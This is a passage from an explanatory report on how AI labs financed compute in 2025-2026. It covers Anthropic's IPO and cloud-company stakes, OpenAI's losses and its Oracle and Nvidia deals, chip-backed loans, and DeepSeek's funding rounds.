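The original owners' percentage falls every year, but the value of their stake rises until the eighth year, when it falls too. The company was worth $355.8 billion after the seventh round, but the eighth-round investors give it a pre-money valuation of $341.7 billion, so they pay 4% less per share than the last buyers did. This is a down round, even though the pre-money valuation has risen 50% every year. Under the formula above, the seventh-round investors' conversion price would fall by 1.7%, and the extra shares they get would dilute everyone else slightly more than the table shows.

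Revenue makes a large difference. If customers paid half the compute bill each year, the original owners would still have 29.7% after eight rounds, and there would be no down round. Even then, few venture funds could finance the later rounds. Rounds of tens of billions of dollars depend on much larger investors, such as fund managers, chip makers, state investment funds and cloud companies.

### Cloud companies as shareholders

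A cloud company that invests in a lab usually sells it computing power as well, so some of the money comes back as revenue. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI from 2019 onwards, and OpenAI paid Microsoft roughly $17.2 billion in 2025 alone.

Anthropic's listing documents describe its funding from cloud companies in unusual detail. Google bought about $10 billion of preferred shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and Amazon bought about $5 billion under one signed in April, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Both also offered more money if certain conditions were met. Anthropic owes the cloud companies minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

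| Investor | Recent share purchase | Further money on offer | Main conditions | Anthropic's minimum cloud spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | Up to $20 billion, until the end of 2030 | Revenue targets and terms in compute contracts | $121.3 billion, to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $5 billion | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Computing capacity milestones | $110.0 billion, to April 2036 |
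| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, agreed in November 2025 | – | – | $44.9 billion, to June 2033 |

Outsiders can't tell how demanding the conditions are, because Google's revenue targets and Amazon's capacity units are blacked out in the published contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

Critics call these deals circular because a cloud company can appear to be paying for its own sales, but this is true of only a small part of Anthropic's payments. Its minimum payments to the three companies total $276.2 billion, several times what they have invested or offered, so most of the money has to come from customers and other investors. If demand for Anthropic's models collapsed, the cloud companies' shares in Anthropic would lose value just as their largest customer was struggling to pay them.

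The cloud companies have profited from the arrangement so far. Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. The cloud companies also take a fee when they sell Anthropic's models through their marketplaces. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), those sales brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Amazon was due to hold 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% after the listing. Amazon's contract caps its ownership at 12%, but Amazon can waive the cap, which may explain the higher projection. The shares generally carry no votes.

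### Parent-company profits

A lab inside a large technology company is funded by the company's other businesses, so it doesn't have to negotiate a valuation or answer to investment funds that want to sell their stakes. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of $132 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. Meta also pays for its AI models from advertising. In China, ByteDance relies on advertising and online shopping, Alibaba on online shopping and cloud services, and Tencent on games, advertising and payments.

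None of these companies reports its AI spending separately. The nearest public measure is capital spending, which at most of them now goes mainly to data centres. ByteDance is private, so its figure comes from press reports.

| Company | Capital spending in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $131 billion, including warehouses |
| Microsoft | $118 billion, including long leases |
| Alphabet | $91 billion |
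| Meta | $72 billion |
| ByteDance | About 150 billion yuan ($21 billion) |
| Alibaba | About 120 billion yuan ($17 billion), year to September |
| Tencent | 79 billion yuan ($11 billion) |

The four American companies spent about $412 billion, more than eight times the $49 billion that the three Chinese companies spent. The comparison is rough, because Amazon's warehouses inflate the American total and the accounting periods differ. It also doesn't measure how much the Chinese companies could have afforded to spend. Tencent said in late 2025 that it was spending less than planned because it could not get enough AI chips.

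Funding from a parent company has limits. Google DeepMind competes for chips with Google's search engine and cloud customers, including Anthropic. Shareholders can also object to the spending. Meta's shares fell about 11% in a day in October 2025 after it raised its spending forecast.

xAI, the lab that Elon Musk founded in 2023, moved from venture finance to a parent company. It raised $20 billion from investors in January 2026. Bloomberg had reported that it lost $1.46 billion in the third quarter of 2025 on revenue of $107 million, and that it spent $7.8 billion in cash over the first nine months of that year. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026 for shares, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX then listed in June and raised $75 billion, or $85.7 billion after its banks used their option to sell extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices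 IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). xAI's investors thus got shares in a listed company only months after the January round.

The lab, now called SpaceXAI, also earns money by renting chips to Anthropic, a rival. SpaceX disclosed a contract worth $1.25 billion a month in its listing documents, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Zinner puts the later total at about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity. But either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027.

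### Going public

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public and lists them on an exchange. Anthropic's took less than six months from the first filing. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent a confidential draft of its prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which reviews such documents before a sale. Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October, added third-quarter results a week later, and then set a price range of $70 to $78 a share. The banks running the sale collected orders from investors. Anthropic set the final price at $83 on 18 November, and trading began the next day.

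Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial amount in any IPO. At $83 a share, this implies about 980 million shares, compared with 825 million in the preliminary plan. Existing shareholders were selling about 3% of the planned total, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company gets none of the money from those shares. Alongside the IPO, Anthropic planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately, including about $10 billion to Google.

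The public offering was about 5% of the company at the offer price. In February, Anthropic had sold nearly 8% for $30 billion. The offering raised almost three times as much for a smaller stake because the company's valuation was higher. A listing also gives earlier investors a market for their shares, although they usually have to wait several months before selling.

Setting an IPO price is difficult. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Selling the same shares at the closing price would have raised nearly $14 billion more. Companies often accept a somewhat lower price to be sure of selling every share.

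MiniMax, a Shanghai lab, had a much smaller listing, raising about $620 million in its Hong Kong IPO in January 2026. It had previously raised money from Alibaba, Tencent, the games company miHoYo and several venture funds. In 2025 it had revenue of $79 million and an adjusted loss of about $251 million. The IPO proceeds would cover about two and a half years of losses at that rate, but would run out much sooner if the lab doubled its compute every year.

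MiniMax's official loss for 2025 was far larger, at $1.87 billion. Its investors could in some circumstances make the company buy back their preferred shares, so accounting rules treated the shares as debt. As MiniMax became more valuable, the debt grew, and the company had to report the increase as a loss. It spent no cash on this, and the debt disappeared when the preferred shares converted to ordinary shares at the listing.

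Anthropic's accounts have a similar distortion. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports a net loss of $42 billion for 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. The charge arose because Anthropic had issued convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, and their value rose with the company's. The operating loss, which excludes such charges, was just over $8 billion.

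### OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was close to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Excluding the donation charges and share-based pay, its adjusted profit was 15% of revenue.

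Anthropic's future bills are much larger. Its signed commitments now total $895.4 billion, almost all of it for compute, and about $69.8 billion is due within a year. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). With the proceeds of the listing, it can pay the first year's bills comfortably. Its ability to pay in later years depends on growth, which slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

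OpenAI remains far more dependent on investors. Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese company SoftBank provided most of the $122 billion it raised early in 2026, though part of Amazon's money was subject to conditions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI was raising more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had completed the first $11 billion. It had postponed its own listing until 2027.

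| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Latest valuation | $1.25 trillion, private round | About $1.5 trillion at the IPO price |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth on second quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Listing | Postponed until 2027 | Nasdaq, since 19 November 2026 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for a lab's model and the cloud company keeps $30, Anthropic's method gives $100 of revenue and $30 of costs, while counting only the lab's share gives $70 of revenue.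 The profit or loss is the same either way.

This difference also explains why OpenAI's annualised revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, was widely reported as $70 billion in September and then as $50 billion in October. Axios reported in October that the higher figure had counted partner sales in full. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) describes another view, that the drop exposed a weak business. If the ratio between the two figures applied to the whole third quarter, OpenAI's revenue would be about $14 billion on Anthropic's method, still behind Anthropic but by much less than the table suggests.

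OpenAI's growth may also have paused. Its annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Price cuts helped it win customers in the third quarter, but it must now sell more to earn the same revenue.

The $11 billion OpenAI has raised so far in its latest round roughly equals its adjusted operating loss for one quarter. 金融界 cautions that this loss differs from cash spent, and OpenAI also has money from its earlier round. But unless its losses shrink soon, OpenAI will need private investors to keep paying for its compute until it can go public.

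## How do labs secure chips they cannot yet pay for?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both ordered computing power worth several times their annual revenue. They can do this because a cloud company, a lender, a landlord or the chip maker first puts up the money for the chips, and the lab promises payments that will cover it. The form of that promise determines who loses money if the lab's revenue is lower than expected.

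### Take-or-pay contracts

A take-or-pay contract obliges a customer to pay for a fixed amount of capacity even if it goes unused. A lab that reserved 10,000 chips for five years at $3 per chip per hour would owe about $263 million a year. If half the chips sat idle, the lab would still owe the full amount, so each hour of use would effectively cost $6 per chip. In return, the cloud company sets the chips aside for the lab. The cloud company can also show the contract to lenders, who are reluctant to finance a data centre without a tenant.

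OpenAI's largest known commitment to a single supplier is its contract with Oracle, worth $300 billion over five years according to Scott (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts Over $300 Billion OpenAI Computing Deal*. That averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualised revenue in November 2026. The companies have not published the contract, so outsiders can't tell what OpenAI would owe if it cancelled.

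Oracle must build the sites for OpenAI before it collects most of the rent. On 20 November 2026, after raising $20 billion in debt and equity that month, Oracle said it had secured all the money it needed to fulfil its OpenAI contract (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Its campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained one of its Astra models, was nearly complete, and it expected to hand over the first Vera Rubin racks at its next large site within weeks. But Oracle doesn't expect its operations to bring in more cash than it invests until the first half of 2028, and its lenders and shareholders still depend on OpenAI to pay.

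OpenAI has also reserved capacity that mostly does not exist yet. In November 2026 it signed a six-year contract for 457 megawatts with TensorWave, a small cloud company that uses AMD chips. TensorWave runs 35 megawatts and plans to exceed 450 by early 2028, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026).

### Paying in advance

A customer can also pay a chip maker before delivery. The chip maker gets cash to buy components and evidence that the order is serious, and the customer gets a stronger claim to scarce chips. Nvidia (2026) reports that customers paid it $15.6 billion in advance in the six months to 26 July 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. It recorded $13 billion of advances as revenue in the same period, so most of these customers evidently paid only weeks or months ahead.

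Advances were about 9% of Nvidia's revenue. Most customers pay shortly after delivery, but Nvidia gives some large customers between 90 days and a year to pay. It offers this credit only to investment-grade customers, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default.

Prepayments matter more to smaller cloud companies. CoreWeave, for example, received $2.1 billion in customer advances in the third quarter of 2026. This was more than its operating cash flow (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*), so its operations would have used up cash without the advances. A lab that prepays may not get its money back if the cloud company fails.

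### Loans secured on chips

CoreWeave also borrows against its chips. It first signs a contract with a customer, then sets up a subsidiary to hold the contract and the chips. Lenders give the subsidiary a loan, which it draws in stages as it buys equipment. The customer's payments go into the subsidiary's account and cover the loan before CoreWeave gets anything. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can take the chips.

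*CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares seven of these loans, which cover 60% to 90% of the cost of the equipment. Their interest rates are 2.25 to 13 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight lending in dollars. One agreement includes both investment-grade loans, which cover 90% of the cost, and riskier ones, which cover 60%. The chips are much the same in either case, so the lenders evidently care more about who is renting the chips than about the chips themselves.

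Two of the older agreements require CoreWeave to repay enough to keep expected contract income at 1.4 times the remaining loan payments, so $1.4 billion of expected income can support $1 billion of payments. A separate test compares the loan with the depreciated cost of the chips, and CoreWeave must make the larger of the two repayments. Under one agreement, if a customer negotiates a cheaper or shorter contract, the loan payments stay the same unless the lenders agree to reduce them.

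These loans still leave CoreWeave with a lot to finance itself. Its debt rose by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and only $8 billion of that was in the deal subsidiaries. The loan principal it must repay in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11 billion in one quarter. In the third quarter, CoreWeave had $3.66 billion in revenue and $846 million in interest expense, which contributed to a net loss of $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

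### Renting a data centre from a separate company

A company can also move a data centre into a separate entity, which borrows to build it and leases it back. Meta did this in October 2025 with Hyperion, its data centre campus in Louisiana. It transferred the land and unfinished buildings to a joint venture owned 80% by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl and 20% by Meta. The venture planned to spend about $27 billion, which Blue Owl's side raised mainly by selling bonds.

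Meta's first lease lasts only four years, with options to extend, while the bonds run for more than two decades. Investors accepted the mismatch because Meta gave a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves within the first sixteen years and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference up to a cap. This arrangement keeps most of the debt off Meta's balance sheet, but Meta still bears much of the risk. The lease was due to start in 2029, so Meta owed no rent on it in 2026.

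OpenAI has weaker credit than Meta, so it needed another company's guarantee for a similar arrangement in Ohio. Nvidia (2026) announced in August that SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer, will build and own a campus and lease it to OpenAI for twenty years. Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of the lease and power payments on the first 4.25 gigawatts. Fortune (2026) cited reports that Nvidia had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion.

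Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults and SB Energy then can't re-let or sell the campus at a similar valuation, according to Augment's *Nvidia Guaranteed Up to $105B on OpenAI's Ohio Lease*. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any payments, according to The State of AI, but that promise would be worth little just after a default. The guarantee takes effect in stages as SB Energy completes the site, starting in 2028 at the earliest. Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by 25 October 2026, when their combined ceiling was $118 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

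In exchange, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating.

### Money from the chip maker

Supplier financing is investment, credit or a guarantee that a company gives to its own customer. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware. The companies never turned this plan into a contract. Early in 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares instead (Tech Times, *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B*, 2026).

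Nvidia's accounts don't show how much of the $30 billion it has paid. It added $31 billion of shares in private companies in the first half of its fiscal year, and in July it still had $25 billion of investments to make.

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, and AMD issued it a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages as it deploys the chips and as AMD's share price reaches a series of targets, the last of which is $600.

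The full 160 million shares were worth about $72.6 billion in late November 2026, according to *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion* (Scott, 2026). If AMD's racks cost as much per gigawatt as the Nvidia racks priced earlier, OpenAI's 6 gigawatts would cost about $214 billion. The warrant would then amount to a discount of about a third, which AMD's other shareholders pay for through dilution.

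AMD's new servers were in full production by July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). As deliveries began, AMD recorded a $1.1 billion non-cash charge in the third quarter for its warrants to OpenAI and to Meta, which has a similar deal. OpenAI and Meta could together end up owning about a sixth of AMD, according to Colliander's *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (2026).

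### Following one dollar

Suppose Nvidia pays OpenAI $1 for new shares, and OpenAI uses the dollar to prepay a cloud company for a new cluster. Racks were 64% of the up-front cost of the 10,000-chip cluster priced earlier, so about 64 cents returns to Nvidia as revenue, ignoring the server makers' share. The rest goes to builders and other suppliers. Nvidia reported a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products) of about 75% for the quarter to October 2026.

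| Step | Change in Nvidia's cash |
|---|---|
| Buys OpenAI shares | –$1.00 |
| Sells racks to the cloud company | +$0.64 |
| Pays for manufacturing and components | –$0.16 |
| Total | –$0.52 |

Nvidia has spent 52 cents and holds shares that cost $1, so it breaks even if the shares keep 52% of their value. An outside investor who paid $1 for the same shares would need them to keep all of it.

Borrowing increases the effect. If OpenAI's dollar covers 30% of the project and lenders provide the rest, the cloud company can spend $3.33. Nvidia then gets $2.13 of revenue and $1.60 of gross profit. It comes out ahead even if its OpenAI shares become worthless, though the lenders could still lose heavily.

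### Do these deals inflate demand?

Critics argue that suppliers are creating some of the demand they report. In November 2025, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. In response, the analyst Daniel Newman asked, "Is this demand real?", Fortune reported. Such deals can also increase suppliers' losses if demand falls. Nvidia has promised to rent up to $36 billion of capacity from AI cloud companies if they can't find other customers, so a fall in demand would raise its costs while cutting its sales.

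Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, acknowledged in August 2026 that some would call its support for AI labs circular financing. She replied that the labs have proven technology and customers, and that a lack of compute limits their growth (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). On this view, Nvidia is sharing a risk that it can judge better than a bank, because it sees the industry's orders and knows how its next chips will affect the value of current ones. However, Nvidia also profits from selling the chips, so its willingness to invest is weaker evidence of a lab's prospects than an outside investor's would be.

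Supplier finance can't account for most of Nvidia's sales. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, estimated that the major frontier labs would account for about 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2026. At that rate, they bought about $25 billion of its products in the first half of the fiscal year. Nvidia's new private shareholdings came to more than that, at $31 billion, but included stakes in other companies as well as labs. Supplier finance could therefore have paid for much of what the labs bought, although the 15% may leave out chips that cloud companies bought to rent to the labs.

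The chip shortage is a better defence of the deals. Nvidia says it can't make enough chips to meet demand, so other customers would probably have bought many of the chips that went to labs it supports. While the shortage lasts, supplier finance mostly changes who gets the chips. But some of the commitments run into the 2040s, and if supply catches up before they end, the financing could start to raise Nvidia's total sales.

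### When revenue falls short

Consider the 10,000-chip cluster again, with about $800 million of equipment. A lab borrows $600 million of this at 10% interest and repays it in four equal yearly payments:

yearly payment = loan × interest rate ÷ (1 – (1 + interest rate)⁻⁴) = $189 million

The lab also leases the building for fifteen years at $36 million a year and spends $18 million a year on power and other running costs. Including the loan payment, its bills total $243 million a year. It expects revenue of $320 million, which would leave $266 million after rent and running costs, or 1.4 times the loan payment.

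The cluster's revenue can fall 24% below plan and still cover its bills. If revenue is 40% below plan, at $192 million, the lab is $51 million short each year. For a gigawatt of similar clusters, the shortfall would be about $2.6 billion a year. The lab must cover the shortfall with money from investors or its other business, or default.

What the lender recovers in a default depends on the resale value of the equipment:

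| End of year | Loan outstanding ($m) | Equipment value, falling 35% a year ($m) | Equipment value, falling 50% a year ($m) | Rent still owed ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 800 | 800 | 540 |
| 1 | 471 | 520 | 400 | 504 |
| 2 | 329 | 338 | 200 | 468 |
| 3 | 172 | 220 | 100 | 432 |
| 4 | 0 | 143 | 50 | 396 |

Suppose the lab defaults just after its second payment. If the equipment has lost 35% of its value each year, the lender can sell it and recover the whole loan. If it has lost 50% a year, the lender loses $129 million. The worse case is more likely when a glut of computing power caused the default, because a glut lowers both the lab's revenue and the price of used chips.

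The landlord still has thirteen years of rent to collect and must look for a new tenant in the same weak market. A guarantee like Nvidia's would partly cover this loss. Under a take-or-pay contract, the lab owes one fixed bill to a cloud company, which owes the lender and the landlord. If the lab stops paying, the cloud company takes the first loss.

### Why labs use several kinds of chip

Large labs spread their orders across chip makers partly because no single one can supply enough. Anthropic uses Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million TPUs. In July 2026 it agreed to take 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, the first of them due in early 2027 (James, 2026, *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*). If one maker's new chip is late, Anthropic can move some of its work to other makers' chips.

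A lab that can switch chip suppliers has more bargaining power. Nvidia's 75% gross margin leaves room for a rival to charge less, and Google and Amazon can offer their own chips without paying that margin. Suppliers may also invest in the lab. Google and Amazon are large shareholders in Anthropic, and AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion alongside its chip deal.

The main cost of moving from Nvidia's chips to TPUs or Trainium is engineering, because software tuned for Nvidia's chips needs extra work to run well on the others. The lab must repeat some of that work for each new generation of chips. A lab with a few thousand chips may spend more on the engineers than it saves. Financing can also limit which chips a lab can choose, as at OpenAI's Ohio campus.

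### The memory shortage of 2026

Using several kinds of chip does little to protect a lab from a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all buy it from the same three manufacturers. New memory factories take years to build, so in the meantime, who gets the memory depends largely on the manufacturers' existing contracts.

Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter to July 2026. It committed to buy up to $160 billion of memory, partly through a deal with the Korean manufacturer SK hynix (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*). By November, its commitments to suppliers and customers totaled $540 billion, and rising costs had led it to revise its pricing for the next fiscal year (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20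 billion*).

Higher memory prices are a smaller problem for a lab than a memory shortage, because a chip maker that can't get memory can't deliver chips at any price. Memory is 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, so a 50% rise in memory prices would add about 32% to that cost. But components are only a fraction of what Nvidia charges, and it could recover the increase by raising its prices about 8%.

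Labs mostly depend on their suppliers' memory contracts. If a lab reserved capacity early, the supplier has probably secured memory for the chips. A lab that buys late must wait or pay more for whatever is available. Anthropic's $5 billion of short-notice rentals in the third quarter shows how expensive late buying can be.

Early buyers lose this advantage if the shortage ends sooner than they expected. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of its supply agreements before it places firm orders, but a lab with a take-or-pay contract must keep paying the agreed price even if newer computing power becomes much cheaper.

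## How did DeepSeek pay for its chips before and after it took investors?

The Chinese lab DeepSeek originally paid for its chips with money from High-Flyer, a profitable hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, already ran. DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in 2026, and raised about 155 billion yuan ($23 billion) in two rounds. Liang supplied 20 billion yuan of this himself.

### High-Flyer's two clusters

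High-Flyer, a quantitative fund that trades on the predictions of computer models, started in 2015 and grew to about 100 billion yuan by 2021. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), an interview with Liang for the Chinese business publication Waves, reports that the fund set up an AI company in 2019 and built two clusters. Firefly I had 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan, or about 182,000 yuan per GPU. Firefly II, which High-Flyer funded in 2021, had about 10,000 Nvidia A100s and cost 1 billion yuan, or about 100,000 yuan (roughly $15,500 at the time) per GPU.

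High-Flyer was one of at most five companies in China with more than 10,000 GPUs when the interview appeared in May 2023, and the others were mostly large technology companies. By the American measure of processing performance, 10,000 A100s equal about 3,150 H100s, so Firefly II would be a small cluster today. In 2021 it was enough to train a large language model, and High-Flyer had it more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

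Liang said that once High-Flyer had bought the cluster, electricity and maintenance came to about 1% of the hardware's cost each year. The interviewer suggested that GPUs lose 20% of their value annually, but Liang thought they lost less, because High-Flyer had sold old cards second-hand for good prices.

### Did High-Flyer foresee the ban?

High-Flyer bought its chips before the United States first restricted the A100 in August 2022. When the interviewer asked Liang why he had stockpiled them, he said the purchases had grown gradually, from a single card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. He said his main motive was curiosity about what AI could do. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had convinced him that progress would require a lot of compute.

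Trading does not explain the cluster's size either. Liang said a few cards would have been enough for investment alone, although some of High-Flyer's wider research was on modeling financial markets. He compared the cluster to a piano that a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play it.

High-Flyer probably bought the chips because it wanted them for research and could afford them, and it was lucky with the timing. Liang cited curiosity, not fear of a ban, and the dates fit his account. The A100 came out in 2020, and High-Flyer was among the first companies in the Asia-Pacific region to get it because it had tested and planned for the chip early. Liang said Chinese cloud companies moved later because they had few customers for large-scale training until 2022. His account may be self-serving, since he gave it after the ban and curiosity is a flattering motive. A Chinese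 buyer in 2021 also had some reason to worry about a ban, since Washington had cut Huawei off from advanced chips in 2020.

### Turning investors away

High-Flyer spun off DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it from its own research budget. Liang said High-Flyer could also redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year. He was not opposed to outside money then and had talked to venture investors, but found that they wanted a product soon and a way to sell their shares later, which did not suit a lab that put research first.

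By July 2024 Liang had stopped looking for investors. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of his second interview with Waves, quotes him as saying that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money in the short term. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said; the problem was the bans on shipments of advanced chips. DeepSeek also charged slightly more than it cost to run its models, so new customers did not add to its losses.

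Liang's later behaviour supports the claim. Tencent, Alibaba and other companies tried to invest once DeepSeek's chatbot had millions of users, but he put them off, according to GZERO Media, citing the Wall Street Journal. He was reportedly worried that investors would interfere with DeepSeek's practice of releasing its models for free. However, a lab that can't buy more chips also has less to spend money on. The 2024 statement shows that High-Flyer could pay for the chips DeepSeek could get, but not that it could pay for a cluster like OpenAI's.

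### Why DeepSeek changed its mind

虎嗅网's *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts High-Flyer's profit at about 5 billion yuan a year. Firefly II cost a fifth of one year's profit. The cluster of 10,000 GB300 chips priced earlier would cost about 7.3 billion yuan, or nearly a year and a half of High-Flyer's profit, even if DeepSeek could buy the chips at American prices.

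The same article claims that a single training run for DeepSeek's V4 model cost more than $500 million, which is hard to believe. At $2 per chip-hour, $500 million would pay for 20,000 H100s for about seventeen months, and DeepSeek probably had far fewer than that until the spring of 2026.

Besides needing compute, DeepSeek was under pressure over pay. From late 2025, large technology companies tried to hire its main researchers, sometimes with packages worth tens of millions of yuan. Start-ups usually compete with such offers by giving staff stock options, the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. But employees find it hard to judge what an option is worth until outside investors have bought shares in a funding round, which sets a price. Reuters also reported in May that DeepSeek was seeking money for both compute and employee benefits.

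### The first round

DeepSeek raised just over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a pre-money valuation of about 367.5 billion yuan. 腾讯科技's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切* lists the main contributions:

- Liang: 20 billion yuan
- Tencent: 10 billion
- CATL, the battery maker: 5 billion
- NetEase, JD.com and the venture firm IDG Capital: 3 billion each
- the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund: 1 billion

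Some English versions give these amounts ten times too large. Chinese speakers count large sums in units of 100 million (亿), so 500亿 yuan is 50 billion, not 500 billion.

Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, dates the close of the round to late May, while other reports say June. One group of investors had paid by 17 June. DeepSeek never announced the round, but two companies with small indirect stakes had to tell their own shareholders about them. A fund backed by the luggage maker Anhui Korrun paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek:

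2.9 billion ÷ 0.008265 = 350.9 billion yuan

The headline figure in AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) is in Singapore dollars, equal to about US$52 billion. The other company, Jiuan Medical, paid 750 million yuan for about 0.21%, which implies a valuation of roughly 357 billion yuan. Both valuations are well below the 418 billion yuan implied by the reported terms, including the new investment. The filings don't state what kind of shares or rights the investors bought, which may explain the gap.

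The terms were unusually favourable to Liang. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that investors had to put their money into an entity that Liang holds and give up their voting rights. They also agreed not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek goes public sooner. The state AI fund was exempt, but its 1 billion yuan bought about 0.24% of the company, so ordinary voting rights would give it little influence.

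Before the round closed, some had expected the Big Fund, a different state fund that invests in semiconductors, to lead it. Jiang (2026) argues in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang led the round himself to keep control of DeepSeek's direction. His contribution did limit dilution, since outsiders got about 7% of the company instead of the 12% they would have got for supplying the full amount. But 虎嗅网 reports that Liang controlled more than 80% of DeepSeek, so he would have kept his majority either way. The conditions on votes and sales probably mattered more to him, because they also prevent investors from pressuring DeepSeek by threatening to sell.

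### The leaked record of the investor meeting

Liang spoke to investors online for nearly four hours during the first round. On 22 July the Chinese publication elsewhere printed 52 remarks from the meeting in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), and a much longer record then spread on Chinese social media. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) reproduces that record from a PDF that dates the meeting to 20 May. Someone had transcribed a recording with speech-recognition software and tidied the result with AI. The PDF doesn't identify the speakers, and 虎嗅网 warns that names and numbers may be wrong.

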